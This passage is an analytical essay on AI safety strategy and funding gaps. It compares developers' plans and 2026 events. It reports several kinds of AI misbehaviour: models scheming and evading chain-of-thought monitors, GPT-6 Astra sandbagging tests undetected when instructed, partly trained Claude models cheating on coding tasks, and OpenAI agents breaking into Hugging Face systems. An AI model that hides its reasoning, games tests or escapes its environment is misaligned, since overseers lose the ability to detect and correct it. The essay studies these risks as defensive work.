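| Clymer | Within three years: full automation of AI research | Warning others, security, readiness to use AI for safety research | Research that AI could soon do faster |

### A plan for a company that won't wait

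Hobbhahn imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays the company by no more than three months. In his median forecast, AI could replace a top researcher in 2027, and companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thinks readers whose median forecasts are later should still give this scenario more than a 10 per cent chance, which he considers high enough to require a plan.

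He assumed that the two or three years left would bring no breakthroughs in alignment research, no major treaties or laws and no change to the basic design of AI models. The company would have to rely on improved versions of the tools that existed in early 2025. He thought that, at a minimum, those tools had to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights and ensure that the first AI to speed up safety research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not scheming successfully. The company could then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the AI's successor safe.

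Most of today's strongest models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. If people can read this reasoning and it reflects the model's real reasons, Hobbhahn would make close monitoring of it the main defence. If not, he would rely mainly on AI control that works without readable reasoning. In either case, the company would keep the other method as a backup. He wanted companies to accept double the running costs for ordinary uses, and up to five times for high-stakes ones, if that kept the reasoning readable. He also wanted them to give low priority to designs that remove it.

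These measures belong to his first layer, along with security, research into why models scheme, and tests of whether the defences work. The second layer contains better training methods, more openness about safety plans, a stronger safety culture, and basic research on interpretability and scalable oversight. Hobbhahn wanted the basic research to continue but thought it too risky to wait for it. He also wondered whether researchers should stop running experiments and write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later.

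Security is an exception to the usual preference for quick work. Hobbhahn asked for at least level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, and doubted that anyone could meet all of level 5 within two or three years. Some protections take years to develop, so a company will have them by the deadline only if it starts before they seem necessary. The IAPS survey's two-year limit counted against such work, but it belongs early in a plan if the other measures are useless without it. For example, a developer can't monitor a model that has been stolen.

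Hobbhahn wrote that leaving out any part of the first layer, his minimum requirements, would very likely end in catastrophe. One commenter thought this was overstated, replying that if the first AI to speed up safety research had readable reasoning that the company monitored, it would very probably not be scheming successfully, even without control as a backup. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

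The concession affects what a company should do first. If each measure only lowers the risk, the company can compare them by how much risk they remove per dollar, and may reasonably leave some out. It would have to finish all of them, and should work on whichever was furthest behind, if every measure were strictly necessary.

Another commenter, Akash, pointed out that the plan covers only what companies and researchers can do if governments stay out. A plan centred on governments would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials and preparations for emergencies. It would also settle what the trailing companies should do if one developer pulled far ahead. Akash accepted that the US government might not act in time but thought its response was hard to predict, since it has changed its security priorities suddenly in the past, for example after the September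 2001 attacks.

Hobbhahn's assumption is reasonable for a plan meant to work in the worst case. But it would be a poor basis for dividing work across the whole field, because nobody would be ready if officials did ask for help.

### Measures a developer can apply at any time

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They conclude that a developer needs an *anytime* approach, with measures it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They therefore favour measures that fit how companies already train models. They accept that some theoretical approaches could offer stronger guarantees, but it is unclear whether these would be ready in time.

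The anytime criterion favours projects that produce usable results before they finish. Suppose two projects would each provide 10 units of protection after five years. One adds 2 units a year, and the other provides nothing until the end. If AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of each of the five years, the gradual project provides 6 units on average and the other provides 2. The second project would have to provide three times as much protection, or 30 units, to match the gradual project's average.

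Shah and colleagues prioritize two dangers, misuse and misalignment. They would address misuse by testing each model for dangerous abilities and, where necessary, restricting access to it, monitoring its use and protecting its weights. To address misalignment, they would first try to train the model well, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In case that failed, they would also limit what the model could access and monitor it closely, as a company would with an employee it could not fully trust.

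They leave out honest mistakes by AI, which they think ordinary safety engineering can largely prevent, and harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, which a single developer can't do much about. Superintelligence and *goal drift*, in which a model's aims change as it learns new concepts, can wait until there is more evidence, because countermeasures are easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability will arise.

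Waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough. Shah and colleagues assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that AI ability doesn't jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they make no assumption about how fast ability grows. Suppose researchers can foresee a danger one model generation ahead and need eight months to develop a countermeasure. They finish four months early if a generation takes 12 months, but if automated research shortens a generation to three months, they finish five months late unless AI also makes the safety work at least 2.7 times as fast.

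The plan therefore requires safety research to accelerate along with the rest of AI research. Shah and colleagues expect this to happen at first, because both kinds of research need code and datasets, which AI can help produce, but they don't know whether it would last. If AI progress stalled altogether, much of their work would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a different kind of AI replaced today's, they would have to rethink many of their plans.

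### Many imperfect checks

Anthropic's essay is named after the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. It starts from the expectation that AI will soon take on important alignment research, which a misaligned model could sabotage. Fully understanding alignment could easily take many years, and competition may not leave that much time. Anthropic therefore prioritizes the easier task of catching a misaligned model and correcting it.

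The company trains a model in the usual way and audits it at several points, using many methods at once, including behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct, and interpretability. If staff find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once the warning signs have gone, the company releases the model and continues to monitor it. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the company should change its plans. Anthropic had already used part of this process on Claude 3.7, when it found partly trained versions cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected the problem.

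The strategy works only if a model passes within a reasonably small number of attempts and that model is aligned. Both conditions depend on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the checks together catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of training attempts produce an aligned model, the company needs about two attempts to get one that passes, and about 5 per cent of passing models are misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the company needs about 17 attempts, and 83 per cent of passing models are misaligned.

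A company that needs many attempts should therefore trust the final model less, because it may have selected a model that evades the checks. Better and more varied checks reduce this risk. In the harder case, checks that caught 99.9 per cent of misaligned models would reduce the 83 per cent to 9 per cent. Anthropic thinks a company might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if it had excellent versions of all the checks Anthropic has in mind. With only two or three checks, even a handful of attempts could be too many.

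The checks must also fail for different reasons. Six checks that each catch half of all misaligned models would together miss fewer than 2 per cent if their failures were independent, but half if they all missed the same models. Anthropic expects that no model of roughly human ability could get past half a dozen good checks at once, and suggests testing this by having researchers deliberately build misaligned models. If one of these models got past the checks, it would expose a weakness. If none did, that would be only limited reassurance, because the researchers could try just a small sample of the ways a model can be misaligned.

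The best fixes that Anthropic's automated researchers found in 2026 also improved scores on hidden benchmarks, which is some evidence that repeated correction doesn't always make tests less informative. But the failures they fixed were already known, and a model far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways past the checks that no human tester would think of. The essay acknowledges that the strategy will probably start failing at that level, and expresses the hope that automated researchers will have found something better by then.

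### Preparing to hand over the research

Clymer's imagined developer, Magma, is responsible and close to the front of the field. It keeps advancing its AI until the AI substantially speeds up its own research, so that Magma still has influence when the most important decisions arrive. Until then, Magma spends most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, building very strong security and preparing to get useful safety research from AI. It leaves much of the other safety work for later, when it will have far more AI labour.

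This plan focuses more than the others on where the developer should end up. Magma could hand over its work to AI trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers, or it could join other developers in a long pause. If neither is possible, it may have to give up its position deliberately.

The plan depends on Magma's leaders being as responsible as Clymer imagines, and on people being able to recognise trustworthy AI research. Its advice to keep advancing also looks worse when several companies follow it. If each stays near the front to preserve its influence, together they shorten the time everyone has to prepare.

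### Ready methods and foundational work

All four plans favour work that will be usable soon and suits the systems companies already build. Most of this work also has measurable results. A company can try a monitoring system on this year's model, count what it catches and improve it, but nobody can yet test and refine a theory of how a superintelligence would pursue its goals in this way.

Some of the worst problems may not be measurable until it is too late. A reader of Hobbhahn's post complained that it said little about alignment itself, because "control only works until it fails". Tests help only if companies stop using the models that fail them, and competition may push companies to keep using those models. The reader also described a common fear among theorists that a small error in specifying an AI's goals becomes disastrous once a powerful system pursues those goals hard enough. If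 the theorists are right, a model could pass every test its developer can devise today, and using the same methods to train a more capable successor could still lead to disaster.

Developers have two replies. One is that other people should do the long-term work. Shah and colleagues think agent foundations, the science of deep learning and mathematical proofs of safety deserve investment, but shouldn't be a leading company's main approach. This division of labour is sensible if somebody else pays for that work, but nobody will if every company and funder reasons the same way.

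The other reply is that AI will do the foundational work once it is capable enough. Shah and colleagues add that this depends on the AI being aligned, because a misaligned AI would not do its best to align its successor, even if safeguards stopped it from causing serious harm. AI control could therefore keep a company safe for a while without giving it the theory it needs next. All four plans also depend on AI to solve at least some of their hardest problems. If people can't tell good AI-written safety research from bad, all four could fail together, so having four plans offers less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

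The reader who complained about Hobbhahn's post observed that agent foundations researchers usually have no plan of their own for the early arrival of advanced AI, because they expect it to end in disaster. He was less pessimistic, and thought that a model trained above all to follow instructions and accept correction might be safe enough to help with the remaining safety problems.

A developer that expects automated research within two years should put most of its safety effort into methods that are ready to use, because nobody has shown that a foundational theory could be finished and adopted in that time. The case for foundational work is stronger for independent funders, especially if the work would help people judge research done by AI or would still be useful if handing research over to it failed.

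### Readable reasoning in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a decline in its *monitorability*, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI called the overall decrease "substantial" in its detailed safety document, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

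These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide something, and its ordinary behaviour appears to have improved. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is weaker evidence of improvement if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, because monitors that caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models behaved equally badly. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real.

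The model's design worried some experts more than its test results. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *looped Transformers*. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and a looped one passes information through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. This means more of the model's reasoning can happen without appearing in words. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

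Three of the 2025 plans had relied on the existing design in some way:

- Hobbhahn assumed that the core architecture would not change, although he allowed that new features might make the reasoning unreadable.
- Anthropic argued that a model trying to evade its checks would have little room to reason silently, provided that recent trends in model design continued.
- Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift partly because current architectures limited how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do, so the danger might not arise without a major change in design.

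Looping weakens a reason for putting off certain problems, and it appeared within two years of these plans. It doesn't overturn the plans, because DeepMind's researchers defined the current way of building AI broadly enough to include looping, and its use in Astra does not show that the model's goals drift. Developers who delay work because of how current models are built should reconsider that decision whenever the design changes.

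It also makes Anthropic's checks less independent if other companies' models change in the same way. According to the essay, readable reasoning would make several of the checks more effective. Suppose three of the six checks in the earlier example depend on readable reasoning, and those three now each catch 20 per cent of misaligned models instead of 50. Even if the failures remain independent, the share of misaligned models that gets past all six checks rises from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent.

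Hobbhahn had anticipated that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay for readable reasoning. Fortune describes Astra's architecture as more efficient, so companies that avoid looping may face higher costs than their competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Daniel Kokotajlo told him that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

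The decline makes interpretability more urgent than it was in Hobbhahn's plan, where most of it was in the second layer. OpenAI now calls for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought, while keeping readable reasoning as a core research goal. A funder could support both, but methods that examine a model's internal activity protect better against further changes in how models reason. Their reliability still needs testing, since a method that works on one architecture may fail on another.

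### What the pauses revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped some other uses of its models in research and was moving them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

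The episode is a useful test of the anytime criterion. DeepMind's researchers favoured measures such as isolated test environments and monitoring because developers could apply them quickly. OpenAI already had test environments and some monitoring, but strengthening them took substantial engineering work and seriously delayed research. A significant number of research tasks were still on hold more than a month after the break-in. A measure that fits current training methods may still take weeks to apply across a large company. Developers that want to rely on such measures in an emergency should install them beforehand and practise using them.

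Monitoring came closer to the plans' goals. Hobbhahn had complained that nobody was trying hard enough to make it work, and thought simple detectors of a model's internal activity would cost almost nothing to run. By August, OpenAI was using such detectors, along with AI investigators to examine suspicious cases. According to Help Net Security, the whole system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but well below the doubling of costs that Hobbhahn was prepared to accept for readable reasoning. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

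OpenAI was also more willing to pause than the pessimistic assumptions implied. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. The two-week pause was well within the three months that Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept. By November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding back one model did not keep the next from the public for long. The pauses show that a developer may accept short delays after a serious incident, but not that it would wait years for a theory of alignment.

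In the November statement, OpenAI also changes how much it relies on each safeguard. It concludes that the Hugging Face break-in showed the danger of relying on isolated environments alone. The company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape isolation. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. This is close to what DeepMind and Anthropic recommended in 2025, although OpenAI adopted much of it only after a failure.

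### Safety cases and shared limits

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used them for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because AI behaviour is hard to predict at each new level of ability.

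Moving the requirement to training is important because a company that checks a model only before release may already have let it act inside its own systems for months. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a review before public release would have come too late.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜 on the guidelines, says the documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone other than the document's writer then looks for flaws and prepares a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September, and by November it said it had introduced safety cases.

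The veto gives cautious leaders real power, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model. The quality of the evidence is a harder problem. Shah and colleagues had already described several arguments that a safety case could use. The simplest is that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm, which they expected might soon be untrue. Another is that the developer would notice and stop any harmful action, which is harder to defend when monitorability is falling. An argument based on a thorough understanding of the model would be stronger, but they thought researchers were far from able to make one.

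Developers who rely on safety cases therefore still need some of the foundational work that the plans put off. A developer can require a convincing safety argument before training, but it can't write one if the science doesn't exist. If the rule is strict, it has to wait or pay for the missing research, but a loose rule lets it approve the run with the evidence it already has. Outsiders could learn how strict the rule is by asking how often reviewers have refused or delayed a run, and what evidence changed their minds.

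By December, OpenAI was asking for limits that would apply to its competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first check would concern monitorability. Altman and Brockman argue that a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals.

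This moves from planning for a single company and responds to Kokotajlo's warning that one developer's restraint means little if others continue. But the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check. OpenAI released Astra after its own tests had found a substantial fall in monitorability. Unless the standard is strict enough to require more work on a model like Astra, agreeing to it would have little effect on what companies do next.

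## Gaps in policy, public advocacy and problems other than alignment

OpenAI's proposed limits would bind its competitors only if they agreed or governments forced them to, and technical research can't bring about either. Some analysts therefore think the most neglected safety gaps are political. Michael Dickens, who built the cautious 2021 spending model, makes the fullest case in *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025), a report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He also argues that research on several other dangers from AI can't succeed in time, so it would be better to slow AI down.

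### Advocacy compared with research

Dickens separates policy research (working out what rules would help) from advocacy (trying to get governments to adopt them). He thinks both technical and policy research receive far more money than advocacy. AI companies pay for a lot of safety research, but he says most of their political spending opposes safety rules.

For policy work in the United States, he cites Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate. A forum post from July 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, gives the underlying figures as 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. One more person would increase the number of advocates by 1.8 per cent or the number of researchers by 0.5 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, the next person should go into advocacy unless policy research is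 at least 3.6 times as good on value and tractability combined.

Short timelines strengthen the argument. Dickens puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25 to 75 per cent. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, gives the same range for five to ten years. Dickens writes that experts would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing a field of AI policy, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but that by then it would probably be too late.

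He goes too far when he says that most safety work suits timelines of two decades or more. In their plans, the leading developers favour methods that are ready within a few years, and the IAPS survey asked about progress within two years. His complaint applies better to academic policy research.

His report also doesn't compare the fields in any depth. He spent three months on it, had no background in policy and spent only an hour on some topics. He chose his two areas, advocacy and animal welfare, before he listed any projects, partly because he thought he was most likely to find good projects there. He didn't seriously try to measure each field's funding. The report gives good reasons to look for gaps in advocacy, but he didn't search technical research for better gaps.

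### Dickens's four projects

Two of his top four projects concern government. One is to talk to policymakers about the risk of extinction from AI. He found seven organisations doing this, some with at most one full-time person working on it. The other is to write bills, since a politician who would support a law may have no time to draft one. Law firms can do most of the drafting. He named only three groups that wrote such bills, one of which had largely shut down.

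The other two projects concern animals. He wants advocates to persuade AI companies to train their models to consider animal welfare. He also wants researchers to spend three to six months looking for plans that would help animals even if AI arrives soon. Company staff told him that the first project wasn't especially hard, and that one leading developer already used an animal welfare benchmark.

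Dickens argues for including animals with a quick calculation: if AI that is aligned with human values has a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly for animals, and work on this gets less than 5 per cent of the resources of AI safety, each dollar could do about four times as much good there. This assumes that the two problems are equally important and tractable, but Dickens thinks the animal problem is probably less important. He also admits that the training project relies on current alignment methods, which he expects to fail for superintelligence. The project can therefore achieve its main purpose only if he is too pessimistic about alignment.

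### How advocacy could do harm

Most objections to advocacy are objections to slowing AI down, because delay would postpone medical advances and any help AI might give against other threats to humanity. Dickens replies that extinction would also deprive all future generations of their lives, and that most estimates put the risk from AI at 10 to 100 times the risk from everything else. If other threats carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, so it would lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably reject a long delay, because many of those people would die before the medical advances came.

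A national law might also slow careful developers while reckless ones elsewhere carry on. He acknowledges this objection but says only that global cooperation could avoid the problem. That answer fits poorly with short timelines, because international agreements are among the slowest kinds of policy.

He disputes the claim that meaningful regulation is politically impossible, pointing out that it is popular with the public and that SB 1047, a California safety bill, passed the legislature in 2024 and failed only because the governor vetoed it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes a double standard in which people respond to huge obstacles in alignment research with huge efforts but treat obstacles to slowing AI as reasons not to try.

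Advocacy can also backfire. Early warnings about powerful AI led some people to start AI companies, because they thought the technology would be safe in their hands, and led others to call for a race with China. Dickens would therefore stress misalignment, which makes AI dangerous whoever builds it. He takes some comfort from studies in which peaceful protests increased public support, but he has no direct evidence about lobbying. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he says he doesn't understand why.

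Dickens's choice of message is disputed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could get politicians to consider extinction risk too. The July post, by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, mostly supports his choice. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or a similar catastrophe, although a commenter found that about 7 per cent raised some kind of loss of control. But the post also cites a 2025 study suggesting that people come to care about AI risk through problems they already worry about, and says that almost nobody else has studied this systematically. Testing messages on real officials would be an inexpensive way to fill this gap.

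Advocates can also turn down a useful compromise. In *The flood*, Leicht describes a federal draft that would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, while overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it outright. Leicht thinks the draft would have brought real gains for safety, though he accepts that the groups might have hoped for a better deal. When timelines are short, a mediocre deal now may be worth more than a better one in three years.

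### Problems other than alignment

AI could go badly even if it does what its developers intend. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists eight ways this could happen: misuse, harm to animals, harm to AI systems, extreme suffering caused by conflict, the gradual loss of human power, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent leaders and moral error. Some of these problems are so neglected that only one person in the world is working on them. The usual formula for prioritizing problems would rank them highly, but Dickens set nearly all of them aside.

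He reasons that if transformative AI can help solve these problems, people gain little by working on them now. If it can't, perhaps because the first such AI fixes its values permanently, he sees almost no hope of solving them in time. He compares them to philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years.

He sees one way out, which is for AI to arrive late enough for people to solve the problems but early enough that they have to start now. He considers this unlikely because it is so specific. But the window is not that narrow. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 48 per cent chance to expert-level AI arriving during the two presidential terms after the current one, a period of eight years.

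The dilemma also assumes that people either solve a problem or don't, which overlooks partial work that takes few resources and can be useful within a year or two. For example, advocates don't need to settle what consciousness is to persuade a company to keep records that would later show whether it had mistreated its models. They also don't need a complete theory of tyranny to recommend that no single executive should control a powerful AI.

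#### Slowing AI as a single answer

Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research:

- studying which approach would help with all the problems at once
- pausing AI development
- building AI of roughly human ability, using it to work on the problems, and pausing before superintelligence
- steering superintelligence towards solving the problems itself

He expects the third to fail without a well-timed pause, because AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. The fourth requires people to train AI on philosophical work whose quality they can't judge, and he knows of nobody working on it full time. A pause seems better to him because it gives people more time for every problem.

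His case is strongest if a single failure would ruin the future. Give each of the eight problems an independent 50 per cent chance of going well. The chance that all eight go well is then 0.4 per cent. Completely solving one of them doubles that to 0.8 per cent, but a pause that raised all eight chances to 60 per cent would bring it to 1.7 per cent, for a gain more than three times as large. If each problem instead affects a separate eighth of the future's value, solving one adds 6 percentage points and the pause adds 10. A campaign for a pause would then have to be more than 60 per cent as likely to succeed as the research, compared with about 30 per cent in the first case. (This leaves out any benefit of a pause for alignment.)

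Dickens himself doubts that a pause would raise all eight chances. Most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so more time might not lead them to better decisions. An aligned superintelligence might also treat both groups better than people would.

His later essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, argues that people can't wait and leave these problems to an aligned superintelligence. If the AI's values are fixed, people have to get them right beforehand. If it obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, whoever controls it first could use it to seize power. He thinks people have to deal with at least misuse and the concentration of power before they build it.

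One reader objected that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to as well. Another thought that solving alignment would leave a political struggle over whose values the AI gets, but no deep theoretical puzzle. Dickens answered that power-hungry people would win that struggle. If so, the most urgent problem other than alignment is political, which supports his preference for advocacy but weakens the claim that philosophical difficulty makes such problems hopeless.

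A third reader also wanted to prepare for a pause, but one that begins when AI can greatly speed up work on these problems and that doesn't leave a few people with too much power. Planning such a pause requires conceptual research on how it would operate and who would control the most advanced AI while it lasted. This research would be useful for any pause, early or late. Dickens had never seen a proper analysis of whether a pause would help with the other problems, although his own recommendation depends on the answer.

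Early conceptual work is worth funding when it is cheap and somebody could act on the answer soon. Someone who already knows how to reduce one danger may do more good by working on that than by campaigning for a pause. A reader who studies inequality and the concentration of power made this point, saying that he supported a global pause but had no idea how he could help bring one about.

### Two other lists of gaps

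In 2025, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy published ten projects that he wanted more people to take on. He spoke only for himself and relied on intuitions from two years of making grants. He had no spreadsheet estimating how much each project would reduce risk, and wrote that he wouldn't trust one.

Early that year, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*. He named five topics that he considered vital but better suited to other people's skills than his own.

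| Subject | Dickens's top projects | The grantmaker's ten projects | Brundage's five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people understand AI | Talking to policymakers | Communications firm, up-to-date literature reviews, fact-checking tools | Conveying how urgent the situation is, teaching people to use AI well |
| Rules and enforcement | Writing bills | Technical research on governance, monitoring of AI companies, AI auditors | A compromise over the EU's AI Act |
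| AI agents | None | Tracking misbehaviour in real use | Technical systems, social norms and legal liability |
| Jobs and the economy | None | Tracking economic effects | Forecasting job losses and planning for them |
| Security and resilience | None | Training security engineers, a plan for spending $10 billion | None |
| Animals | Two projects | None | None |

All three lists include explaining AI to people with influence and turning safety ideas into rules. This agreement is evidence that such work matters, because the three writers chose their projects for different reasons, but the evidence is modest because they belong to the same small professional community. None of them scored value, tractability and neglectedness separately.

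Dickens and the grantmaker disagree more about how to influence policy. Dickens wants people to lobby for laws, while the grantmaker's projects mostly produce information and tools for others to use. One of his readers doubted that there was much demand for a communications firm and thought organisations should learn to explain their own work.

Some of these ideas have become more urgent. Brundage wanted infrastructure for AI agents, comparable to traffic lights and railway tracks, including credentials that distinguish people from machines without revealing a person's identity. His topic and the grantmaker's plan to track misbehaviour both look well chosen after the incidents of 2026, in which agents reached external systems. The $10 billion plan would set out programmes and budgets that a government or a newly wealthy donor could fund immediately, and the fortunes of Anthropic's founders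 now make such donors more likely.

### How long different policies take

Some kinds of policy work take at least a hundred times longer to pay off than others. The delays below are rough estimates, and each row is based on one or two examples.

| Kind of policy | Likely delay | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | Weeks to months | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | The company changes its rules |
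| Executive action | Months | A US order on cyber risks in 2026 | A later decision reverses it |
| Legislation | One to several years | The EU's code of practice for AI developers | Vetoes, lobbying, slow enforcement |
| Treaties | Four years or more | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Rival governments refuse to sign |
| Building a field | 10 to 20 years | Dickens's route to a consensus on AI policy | AI arrives first |

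*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives an example of executive action. After the cyber abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed officials earlier in 2026, the White House met the company and issued an order. The order nearly failed and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Executive action can also be slow. The government's AI Action Plan had endorsed screening DNA orders, a cheap measure that experts had recommended for years, but screening was still not compulsory in July.

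Legislation can fail late in the process. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 forum post, describes a bill that would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to certain other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. Enforcement can also begin long after rules are drafted. When Brundage wrote in early 2025, the third draft of the EU's code of practice was due soon, but enforcement was not to begin until August 2026.

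A law that takes 18 months might well arrive too late. The AI Futures Project forecasts a roughly even chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. For such a law to take effect by then, politicians would have had to start work on it by mid-2026. A treaty is even less likely to be ready. The international agency in the table took four years to create, and the AI Futures Project's hopeful scenario, published in July, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029.

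These delays begin when the work does, so preparing earlier can shorten them. If a crisis makes politicians willing to act, but only for six months, a bill that needs nine months of drafting and negotiation won't be ready in time, while one that already has a text and sponsors might pass. This is a good argument for Dickens's second project, even for people who expect Congress to do nothing this year.

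Preparation also affects whether politicians treat an event as a crisis. The July post uses three conditions from the activist Holly Elmore: people must already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and it must suggest an obvious next step. Mythos met these conditions for cyberattacks but not for loss of control. According to the post, many officials asked whether it was all hype.

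### Whether advocacy is still neglected

Politicians were paying far more attention to advanced AI by mid-2026. The July post reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and that the number had been doubling every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by about October 2027. But talking is only an early step, and the post counts about three members at the most advanced stage. It also names three senators who had introduced bills.

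Political advocacy on AI has also attracted money, especially for elections. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports unusually large donations by AI company employees, particularly at Anthropic, directly to political campaigns. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that wants light regulation, still had $31.5 million in July after giving $20 million to its affiliates. Axios added that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

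Direct lobbying looks much more one-sided. *Stop donating to AI safety research* compares more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the largest safety lobbying group. The comparison is imperfect because it sets one group against a whole industry, and some of the industry's money probably went to issues unrelated to safety. The post also counted only three policy grants among the 158 AI grants it found from Coefficient Giving in 2025. A commenter listed five more recipients, and the author admitted that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method.

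Low total spending is less informative to a donor in lobbying than in research, because lobbyists have opponents. In a simple contest model, each side's influence equals its share of all the money spent. If the safety side had $310,000 against the industry's $100 million, another $1 million would raise its share by about 1 percentage point. If it already had $10 million, another $1 million would raise its share by 0.8 points, whereas the logarithmic rule would predict that the gain shrinks to about a thirtieth. If the safety side had $310,000 and the industry doubled its spending, the extra $1 million would add only half a point. Higher industry spending can therefore make safety lobbying look more neglected while reducing what each new dollar achieves.

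Dickens cites a book on lobbying which found that most factors didn't predict which side would win. One of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed, so hiring a few of them might matter more than matching the industry's budget.

The value of repetition is another reason to distrust simple counts. The July post cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing. If officials start to act when several independent people tell them the same thing, returns can rise at first, and the third group to visit a ministry may do more good than the first. Funders would then be wrong to reject a project because "somebody already covers that institution", or to assume that the least visited institution is always the best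 one to visit next.

The post recommends at least as many advocates as researchers in US policy, and perhaps three times as many. Its author acknowledges that he runs an organisation that would benefit. The ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate is from 2025. If the number of advocates has doubled since then and the number of researchers hasn't changed, the ratio is now 1.8 to one, and a modest difference in tractability could reverse the advice.

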